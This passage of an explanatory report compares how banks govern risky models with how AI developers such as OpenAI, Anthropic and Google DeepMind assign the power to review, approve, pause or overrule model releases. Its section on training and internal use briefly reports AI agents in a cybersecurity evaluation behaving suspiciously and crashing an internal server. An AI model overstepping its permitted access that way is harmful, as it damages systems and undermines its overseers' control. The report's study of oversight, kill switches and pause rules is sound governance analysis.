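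The reviewer has no vote but can affect the outcome indirectly by challenging the model's risk rating, which reviewers may do. OSFI wants banks to give each model a rating, which determines how senior the approver must be and helps determine what limits the bank places on the model's use. If the reviewer persuades the bank that the car-loan model belongs in the highest category, the decision might move from a department head to a committee that has no lending targets.

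In Canada, OSFI will expect approval decisions throughout a model's life, including decisions on whether the bank should keep using it. A reviewer who failed to stop the car-loan model in May can recommend against it again after the autumn defaults. For models that carry more than negligible risk, the bank must also record who reviewed the model and who approved it, so that anyone who later investigates a failure can find both names.

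### The American replacement of 2026

In guidance issued in April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other American agencies still want the people who challenge models to have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", which is at least as demanding as the 2011 wording. But the agencies say little about how challengers are to do this. They left out the 2011 sentence that gave control staff authority to restrict models, and the one that gave validators explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings. They also dropped the statements that a bank should not allow the use of a seriously deficient model and should reject one that it cannot repair.

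The new text mostly describes good practice, whereas the old one set out what banks should do. When a model performs much worse than expected, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust or redevelop it. Limits on use remain as an example of a control a bank might choose, but the agencies don't say who may impose them. They say sound governance makes clear which individuals are responsible for key activities, and they leave other decisions about roles to the bank.

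The biggest practical change may be to the timing of validation. The agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that an urgent business need, among other circumstances, may require a bank to use a model before validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and decide on suitable controls. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff granted such exceptions temporarily, and the agencies suggested a deadline for finishing the validation. The new text doesn't mention a deadline or a need for anyone's permission. The business need may well be urgent, but a head of lending with customers waiting will nearly always think it is.

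The change has some merit. The agencies explain that they drew on fifteen years of supervision and on comments from the industry, and that practices suited to one bank may be wrong for another. They also say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is partly right, since putting reviewers in a separate unit does not make them better at finding faults. But a bank can still ignore a rigorous review, and the 2011 sentence about control staff was meant for banks that did not want to act on a sound one.

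The guidance also covers less. The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, and exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The car-loan model would probably still count because its default rate comes from statistics, even though its last step is only multiplication. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted its version of the Federal Reserve and OCC text in 2017, it generally exempted only banks with less than $1 billion.

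A bank that gave its control staff authority to restrict models under the old guidance can keep that policy. But the agencies have said they will not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance, so a risk manager defending that authority can no longer say that supervisors expect it.

### Banks' own use of generative AI

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but applies to other kinds of AI. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI methods in general, with no exemption for generative systems. The OCC said in April that the three American agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on managing model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. A request for information invites comments but does not create rules.

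The request does not appear to have come out by the end of November 2026. In June, a Reuters report carried as CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned. The FDIC later published its own request, but it covers the agency's examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions AI agents and frontier models there among several threats, and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments.

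On 4 November, the OCC published a separate framework for examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", a term it uses to include ordinary generative AI and agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. But it directs examiners' attention to whether a bank has procedures for suspending an AI system and reversing harmful actions.

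The OCC's main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In an OCC example cited in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps staff with drafts. Riskier uses "may warrant" more independent validation and tighter limits on what the agent does by itself. A system the bank approved for internal research may need another review before customers interact with it. Almost all of this is optional, and a bank that gave nobody the power to suspend an agent would not break any rule in the framework.

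Examiners have been asking about that power anyway. The June report said they wanted to know whether banks had "kill switches" for AI. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by October American regulators were asking how banks approved the actions of AI agents and how they could shut down autonomous systems. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. A kill switch also differs from a validator's refusal because it stops a system that is already running.

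The gap in the American rules makes a comparison with AI developers awkward. Bank validators who judge generative models or agents do the work most like a safety reviewer's, but they have less written support from American supervisors than validators of car-loan models had in 2011.

### How far "validators' veto" is accurate

| Text | Reviewer's power | Who can approve or restrict | Exception route |
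|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2011 (SR 11-7; replaced in April 2026) | Challenge developers and users; take findings higher | Control staff can restrict; approver not named | Control staff may waive usual validation steps temporarily, subject to deadlines and limits on use |
| Britain, SS1/23 (in force since May 2024) | Recommend for or against approval; go to the board | A committee or individual approves; a control function may restrict | Temporary, with adjusted output and the support of stakeholders and senior management |
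| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | Recommend for or against approval; challenge the risk rating | A separate approver, often a committee or senior managers | Approval despite known weaknesses, with compensating measures or a justification |
| United States, 2026 (SR 26-2) | Standing and influence "to effect any change" | Not named | Use before validation, for example for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |

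None of these supervisors requires a bank to give its validators a binding veto. In Britain and Canada, a validator's rejection of a model is a recommendation to whoever decides whether to use it. Under the 2011 American guidance, control staff could restrict a model's use in response to a validator's finding.

It is also unclear whether the control staff or the approver has a veto. No supervisor says that a restriction must stay in place if the chief executive orders it lifted. The PRA and OSFI do not bar business managers from the committee that approves models, and OSFI expects the approver to consider the bank's strategic objectives as well as its appetite for risk. If the head of lending's superior chairs that committee, the people who want the car-loan model may also decide whether to approve it.

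Under the 2011 guidance and the British statement, a model should normally stay out of use until someone validates it or makes an exception. A validator who has not finished can therefore delay a launch without rejecting the model, and the lenders have to ask for permission to proceed. Validators have this power regardless of rank, because validation normally comes before use. The 2026 American text weakens it by allowing a bank to use a model before validation when the business need is urgent.

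Bank supervisors usually describe two separate jobs. Validators find a model's faults, and a control function or an approver has the power to act on them. Describing supervisors' expectations as a "validators' veto" merges these jobs, although a bank can go further than its supervisor asks and let its validators refuse a model outright. An AI developer's safety team that only advises should therefore be compared with a bank's validators, who often have no more formal power over approval. Whoever at the developer can restrict or refuse a release should be compared with the bank's control staff and approvers.

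## How bank reviewers have used the power to block

Reviewers with written authority to block a model do not always use that authority. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office needed an independent review group to approve its new risk model. The group found that the office was running the model on error-prone spreadsheets but approved it anyway. The portfolio whose risk the model measured lost about $6.2 billion that year.

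The Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One trader took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. A task force of the bank's managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report two months later.

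### An approval with conditions

The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose in a day. A VaR of $95 million, the office's limit, meant that the bank expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. The office's VaR exceeded the limit in January 2012.

Although the office could have sold some of its positions, the bank temporarily raised the limit because it expected a new model to produce a lower VaR, as JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) records. As a result, other people at the bank were already counting on the model's approval when the reviewers assessed it.

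Staff in the office had a respectable case for a new model, since they thought the old one overstated the risk. But the new model's developer reported to the trading side, and the office wanted a decision quickly. The task force found some evidence that the Model Review Group sped up its work under this pressure and may have become more willing to overlook practical problems.

The group had noticed at least one of the problems. Staff were copying data into spreadsheets by hand, which the group described as "error prone". It also asked for only limited back-testing. At the end of January it approved the model with an action plan that required the office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the group had no grounds to believe the office could do this on the agreed timetable. The office never automated the calculation, and neither the group nor the office's own risk staff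 checked afterwards.

The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee. With the same positions, the office went from $37 million over its ordinary limit of $95 million to $29 million under it. If VaR under the new model was half what it was under the old one, the limit now allowed positions that the old model would have measured at $190 million, so the bank had in effect doubled the limit without any executive having to argue for the increase.

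One of the spreadsheet errors helps explain the fall. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the correct answer is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The task force thought this probably halved the measured volatility. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" in remarks quoted in International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. In May the bank dropped the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

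### Whether a refusal would have prevented the loss

The traders roughly tripled the face value of the portfolio's contracts in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. If the Model Review Group had refused, the office would have stayed above its VaR limit until the traders shrank their positions or an executive raised the limit again.

The second outcome is quite plausible. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April 2012, so its staff were evidently used to exceeding them. A refusal might have achieved no more than an email from a senior executive approving a higher limit. Even that would have been useful, because the executive would have had to look at a rising VaR and put their name to the decision.

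The Model Review Group was in a stronger position than the office's own controls because it was outside the office and the office needed its consent. Some of the office's risk managers told the task force that they did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the office's Valuation Control Group, which checked the prices that traders put on their own positions, was ineffective.

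Much of this account comes from the bank's investigation of itself. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, told Fortune (2013) that hiring outside law firms did not make the bank's reports less biased if JPMorgan employees directed the review. He thought the review should have established how the bank came to dismantle the risk models that were meant to protect it. His criticism applies most strongly to the question of which senior people were to blame. The task force's findings on the model's approval are easier to believe because they embarrass the bank. JPMorgan Chase also accepted consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC in January 2013, and many of the orders' requirements matched its own investigators' recommendations.

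### Loans that needed a second person's approval

We cannot judge from one bad approval whether binding review usually helps. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studies about 75,000 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers could grant the safer loans on their own, but a risk manager made the final decision on riskier ones.

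The bank's computer sorted applications by the applicant's rating and by the size of the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The rating ran from 1 (best) to 12 and was based on facts such as income and existing debts. Until April 2009, only loans larger than the property's value went to a risk manager. Such loans were possible because the bank sometimes financed taxes and brokers' fees as well as the purchase. From May 2009, risk managers also reviewed some smaller loans to applicants with poorer ratings. Over the whole period, about 11% of applications needed a risk manager's approval.

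The risk managers received the riskier applicants, so a simple comparison of default rates would be misleading. Of the loans the risk managers approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the loans that officers approved alone. Berg used two methods to account for this difference in risk.

His first method uses the May 2009 rule change. He compared default rates before and after it for the types of loan that the bank began sending to risk managers. He then adjusted for how default rates changed over the same period among loans the new rule did not affect, so that he would not mistake an improving economy for an effect of review. The odds of default fell by almost 60%. They fell abruptly in May 2009, whereas an improving economy would probably have lowered them gradually.

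The second method compares applicants just on either side of the cut-off. After May 2009, applicants for loans worth between 90% and 100% of the property's value did not need a risk manager's approval if they were rated 5, and 4.36% of their loans defaulted. Applicants rated 6 looked slightly riskier on paper but did need approval, and 2.54% of their loans defaulted. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimates that review lowered the default rate at the cut-off by about 2.8 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds.

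These effects are large. The main reason to doubt them would be some other difference between applicants on the two sides of the cut-off. Berg found no jump there in loan size, borrower age or the other characteristics he could measure, and staff told him that the bank used the cut-offs only to decide which loans went to risk managers.

### Authority, incentives and seniority

The risk managers had less information than the loan officers. They all worked in one city, saw electronic copies of the documents and never spoke to borrowers. They also seem to have contributed more than experience the loan officers lacked, because review reduced defaults by about as much on loans from experienced officers as on loans from new ones. Berg did not measure the risk managers' skill.

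He attributes the result to their different incentives. Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers had a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them when too many loans defaulted. In one of his examples, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that plainly needed refurbishment, but they had not budgeted for the work and could not afford it. The loan officer had a reason to overlook the cost, but the risk manager did not and rejected the application.

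The study cannot separate the effect of the risk managers' incentives from the effect of their authority. Every application that crossed the cut-off went to a risk manager who had no interest in lending more and whose decision the loan officer had to accept. The bank had no group of loans on which risk managers only gave advice. The formal case for a veto predicts that loan officers paid to lend more would mostly have ignored such advice, but Berg's data do not test that prediction. DeYoung (2014) discussed the paper at a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago conference, in *Session on "Risk Management"*. He called the results economically large and very robust but said he needed to know more about the underlying process to make full sense of them.

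Other evidence covers whole banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of the risk-management function at more than seventy large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its board risk committee met often.

Companies with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis owned fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later did so much damage. They also held fewer risky trading assets and had healthier loans. Cautious companies may choose to appoint powerful risk officers, so their caution could explain both the high scores and the lower risk. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing each company with itself over time and allowing for any effect of past risk-taking on its later choice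 of controls. Companies still took less risk when their scores were higher.

The index is a better measure of seniority than of the power to block. A chief risk officer whose salary is close to the chief executive's may have no formal right to stop anything, but is probably listened to. The study is good evidence that a reviewer's standing matters, and it suggests that the rank and pay of a safety team's leader may matter too. It does not show whether a well-paid adviser is more effective than a junior employee with a veto. A score for a whole company can also hide a weak department. For example, the risk managers who felt unable to challenge JPMorgan's traders worked in one office of a very large bank.

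### How often reviewers refuse

The risk managers in Berg's study accepted about 80% of the mortgage applications that reached them. A committee that approves models may refuse a much larger or smaller share.

The rate gives an estimate of how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. For example, of 100 applicants near the cut-off, 5 might default within two years if everybody got a loan. If the risk manager rejects 20 of them and the default rate among the other 80 falls by half, to 2.5%, then 2 of those 80 default. The other 3 who would have defaulted must be among the 20 rejected applicants, which is 15% of that group.

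Berg also arrives at 15%, but his formula, which treats a third of applicants as rejected, gives 10%. Even at a 10% default rate, or 5% a year, the bank would probably have lost money on these loans. It expected to lose about 31% of the debt when a loan that needed approval defaulted, so its losses would have been about 1.6% a year, against a margin of roughly 1%.

This calculation assumes that the whole improvement came from rejections. Some of it may have come from loan officers taking more care with applications, or withdrawing weak ones, because a risk manager would see them. In slides for the Chicago conference, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against making someone a saint. He says the Catholic Church rarely rejected candidates because the devil's advocate's presence was enough to enforce appropriate behaviour. A low refusal rate, like a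 low rate of overrides, is therefore consistent with either a powerful reviewer or a timid one.

The 80% is even harder to interpret because it was partly a target. The risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which kept them from refusing too many. Such a commitment is a sensible remedy for overcaution if the quality of applications stays about the same, but in a month when most applications were bad, it would push a risk manager to approve some that should have been refused.

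A refusal rate also doesn't capture attempts to avoid review. Some loan officers at Berg's bank changed the figures they had entered until an application no longer needed the reviewer's approval. When Berg used their first entries instead, the estimated effect of review fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loans that a bank granted or refused solely on figures that loan officers entered. Officers whose pay depended on volume often made several attempts to get a loan approved, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

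Whole banks have done something similar with the models that set their capital requirements. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that banks systematically under-reported their risk under rules that relied on such models, and did so more when they had more to gain. No manager at a bank can overrule the supervisor who approves these models, but the power to refuse a model is of limited use if the supervisor cannot tell that its risk estimates are too low.

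### The temptation to approve with conditions

JPMorgan's experience suggests an argument against giving reviewers binding power. A reviewer who blocks a launch has to face the people whose work was stopped. Approving the launch with conditions avoids that quarrel and still records that the reviewer noticed the fault. An adviser can be blunter, because a harsh memo does not halt anything by itself. On this view, the Model Review Group might have written a more damning report about the spreadsheets if the office had not needed its consent.

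This is a reasonable worry, and the risk managers' commitment to accept a certain share of loans shows that people with the power to refuse can be pressed to use it sparingly. But advisers also have to get on with their colleagues, and may soften their memos to do so. A blunt memo also does little good if its reader gains by ignoring it. Even with binding power, Berg's risk managers refused one application in five.

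JPMorgan's model review group arguably attached the wrong kind of condition to its approval. The approval took effect at once, in exchange for a promise of later repairs. The Chief Investment Office could therefore use the model immediately, and it faced no consequences when it failed to automate the spreadsheets.

The group could have insisted on the repairs first. If the office could not wait, the group could have told it to run both models and use whichever VaR was higher until the repairs were finished. It could also have approved the new model for thirty days, with the old one to return unless the group confirmed the automation. That would have brought back the old model at the end of February, while the traders were still adding to their positions and some weeks before the office's managers stopped them in late March. It is unclear whether anyone would have enforced the limit.

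An AI developer that limits a model to a few customers until it has fixed a fault is using the first kind of condition, since the limit applies from the first day. If it releases the model to everyone and promises to add monitoring next month, it is doing what JPMorgan did.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because a reviewer who is afraid to refuse may also be afraid to set a short deadline. Separating the job of describing faults from the job of stopping the model, as British and Canadian supervisors do, should help a little. A validator who only recommends can describe a fault plainly, though the person who has to stop the model may then give in instead.

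The number of decisions probably matters too. Berg's risk managers usually ruled within a day or two, and they handled thousands of small loans, so no single refusal was remarkable. The Model Review Group had one model to review and a whole trading office waiting for the result. A safety reviewer at an AI developer, who may see only a handful of major releases a year, is in much the same position as the Model Review Group.

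## Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule at AI developers

OpenAI's safety reviewers have less formal power than JPMorgan's Model Review Group had. The company can release a model over their objection, and its chief executive can decide without hearing from them.

AI developers set out these roles in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards that different model capabilities require. A framework is the nearest thing an AI developer has to a bank's model-risk policy. Banks used a supervisor's guidance to write their policies, whereas developers mostly set their own rules. In February, Anthropic (2026) still described its framework as voluntary.

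### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates a danger with no precedent. In cybersecurity, that could be a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

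The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It works from two reports. In the first, staff compile the results of automated tests of what the model can do. The group then determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or tests by outsiders. The second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, what safeguards exist, how well they work and how much risk remains. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones.

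A reviewer might discover, five days before launch, that a determined user can get a new model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If the model had reached High capability in cyberattacks, the finding would belong in the second report. The group might recommend that OpenAI first release the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. That recommendation would go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to launch.

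The group's power over releases is therefore advisory, but it approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm could come about and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework. Its findings on thresholds also matter, because OpenAI has promised not to release a model that counts as High without sufficient safeguards. An executive who accepted that finding would break the company's policy by launching with no safeguards, but could reject a safeguard the group proposed as excessive and stay within the policy. OpenAI does not say plainly whether Leadership can also overturn the finding itself, though "all final decisions" suggests that it can.

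A British bank's validator can hold up a model just by not having finished the review. OpenAI ruled this out for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) by writing that Leadership can decide "without the SAG's participation" and that the group cannot "filibuster". There is good reason to let Leadership switch off a dangerous model without waiting for a committee, but OpenAI has a separate fast track for urgent risks, and it did not limit Leadership's power to emergencies or to decisions that make things safer.

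Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. The chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decision the group needs. So the person whose launch the group may oppose chooses its members every year. Senior managers also appoint a bank's head of model risk, but Britain's PRA expects validators to be able to take a concern to the board. OpenAI describes no such route for the group, although any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework.

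OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is a reasonable precaution against an overcautious reviewer, but it also pushes the group towards approving with conditions, which is what went wrong at JPMorgan.

The group may have more authority than this suggests, because its members are senior people whose technical judgement the chief executive probably relies on. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not named the group's members in the framework. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the group had worked for two months under Sandhini Agarwal, who was in effect making all the decisions about which safeguards were necessary. If so, Agarwal had much more influence than an adviser formally has. But this is weak evidence, because it is a spokesperson's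 description of a colleague, given just as the company was publishing a new policy.

The group also depends on whoever runs the tests. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the group may now be getting its evidence from people spread across other teams, under different managers. That would change OpenAI's safety review more than most amendments to the framework would, and OpenAI could do it without amending the framework.

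### Training and internal use

OpenAI's framework covers release most fully. A High model needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

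Of the framework's provisions, this comes closest to a binding refusal, because it takes effect without anyone's recommendation. But it ends when OpenAI specifies the missing safeguards, and the framework does not require anyone outside the usual chain of command to agree that they are adequate.

OpenAI has since had to apply the rule. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated the Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. It promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), but does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

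Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, complains that OpenAI improvised its safeguards for Astra only when it needed them. This is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had stopped some training for two weeks and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met new security requirements. But the complaint seems right about the documentation, because the people who judged those requirements sufficient had no published standard to judge them by.

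In the same August post, OpenAI described a rule that gives junior staff something close to a power to stop work. An automated system monitors models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt is therefore enough to cause a pause, whereas the Safety Advisory Group's doubts go into a memo that Leadership may reject. OpenAI does not say who can restart the activity.

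The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in show why this default matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Under the August rule, the people who wanted to continue would have had the burden of proof.

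OpenAI went further in November. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. On paper this is approval authority, but OpenAI does not say who conducts the reviews or who signs them off. It says only that the reviews' determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee.

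That "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that the group now reviews only some of the decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope and makes a recommendation. If it now reviews only some, OpenAI has extended safety review to more decisions but made review by this group, its best-known reviewers, optional.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

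On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, largely for lawmakers. It explains how the company meets the requirements of California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The new document describes much the same process with fewer named roles. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for more development and internal use, and OpenAI may deploy it. The passive voice leaves the approver unnamed, much as it did in the American bank guidance of 2011. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives Leadership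 the final say.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It points out that the new framework contains no instruction to stop developing a Critical model and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. The new framework also does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' input. Not For Private Gain argues that these omissions matter because OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, which leaves out its more demanding promises.

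Two of these criticisms are sound. The instruction to halt is missing, and internal use is covered only where a model might get round the company's oversight. The complaint about outside experts is weaker, because the older promise also had large gaps. OpenAI would work with outside testers if it thought a deployment warranted it, and "when available and feasible". The reference to the older appendix partly answers the complaint about the Safety Advisory Group, though offering "additional detail" elsewhere does not make that detail a rule.

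The new framework also covers a wider range of risks than the Preparedness Framework, a point its critics overlook. It applies to single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reviewer worried about a cyberattack that might cost $5 billion would therefore find more support in the new framework, although it is supposedly the weaker of the two. The new framework also includes the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

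Under the new framework, OpenAI also promises better records. When it accepts the remaining risk from a model, it will document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group inform the justification "as available and appropriate". An executive who overruled the group on a model covered by the framework would therefore have to justify the decision in writing, but would not necessarily have to answer the group's objections.

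### Anthropic's officer, executives and trust

Anthropic used to give one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the power to approve decisions on training and deployment, which no member of OpenAI's advisory group has. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, the officer approved these decisions based on assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a powerful model could go ahead under its existing safeguards. Before any such deployment, they shared the decision and the supporting report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

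On paper, this gave the officer approval authority. If the chief executive wanted to launch and the officer did not, the launch was not approved, although the policy gave no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief science officer with a founder's shareholding clearly fails the bank supervisors' test of independence. But very few bank validators have a co-founder's standing, and an objection from Kaplan would be hard to ignore. Effective challenge needs competence, influence and the right incentives, and the arrangement lacked only the incentives.

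Anthropic's 2025 policy also constrained the company more than its current one does. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". If it could not do that, it would restrict or withdraw the model and pause training of comparable models until its security was good enough. A reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate could therefore cite a rule that required the company to stop.

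Version 3.0 removed much of that when it took effect on 24 February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin believes the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead organised the policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of its own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose.

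The change probably matters a good deal to a reviewer inside Anthropic. Before February, the reviewer had to show that the safeguards fell short. Now the reviewer may also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead for a pause to be worthwhile, a question on which executives and the sales team know more. Anthropic said it based the revision on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The section on competitors below discusses a serious argument for the revision.

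The trust later gained some powers through version 3.2 of the policy, of 29 April, which authorised it to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, keeps external review as part of the Risk Report process. Approving the reviewers is a useful power, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. But this power only covers who checks a report, and a critical review could embarrass Anthropic's executives without stopping a launch.

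Anthropic also reviews models before its own staff use them, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this process. The report includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, the company's own AI model, which may catch mistakes but falls short of what banks mean by independence. Calvin's complaint about internal use concerns a different document, Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements the main policy. According to thezvi, he objects that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI have both covered internal use less firmly in the documents they wrote for compliance than in the policies they wrote for themselves.

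Anthropic's leaders can still hold a model back. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of costly choices, including a delay to the company's Mythos model. A chief executive can always be more careful than the policy requires, but reviewers have to rely on the chief executive choosing to do so.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four large developers published frameworks in 2025 that also mostly leave the decision to senior people. All four revise these documents, so the 2025 texts may not match their current rules.

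Google DeepMind came closest to requiring consent. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025), staff write a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. A model that has reached a dangerous capability level can be released only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The same applies to some large internal deployments. This resembles the British banks' model approval authority, in that one group makes the case and another rules on it. The ruling's independence depends on who sits on the body and whether they are also responsible for the product.

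Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who received the test results and a recommendation. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, reviewers from several disciplines examined the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In August 2025, xAI assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers. A risk owner is responsible for reducing a risk, and so is closer to a bank's model owner than to a validator.

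| Developer and text | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Release; some internal use; development of Critical models |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, where appropriate | Not named; refers to the *Preparedness Framework* | Mainly release; some internal use |
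| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025 version | Staff who test capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and deployment |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Release; some large internal deployments |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who prepare a recommendation | Executive officers or delegates | Deployment; a pause in development if a risk cannot be reduced |
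| Meta (February 2025) | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Release; development of the most dangerous models |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners for particular dangers | No separate approver stands out | Mainly deployment |

### Rejecting advice and accepting risk

OpenAI wrote that Leadership can "approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company promises to keep a record of the group's decision and reasoning, but does not promise to record Leadership's reasons for rejecting it, so Leadership could overrule the group without explaining why in writing.

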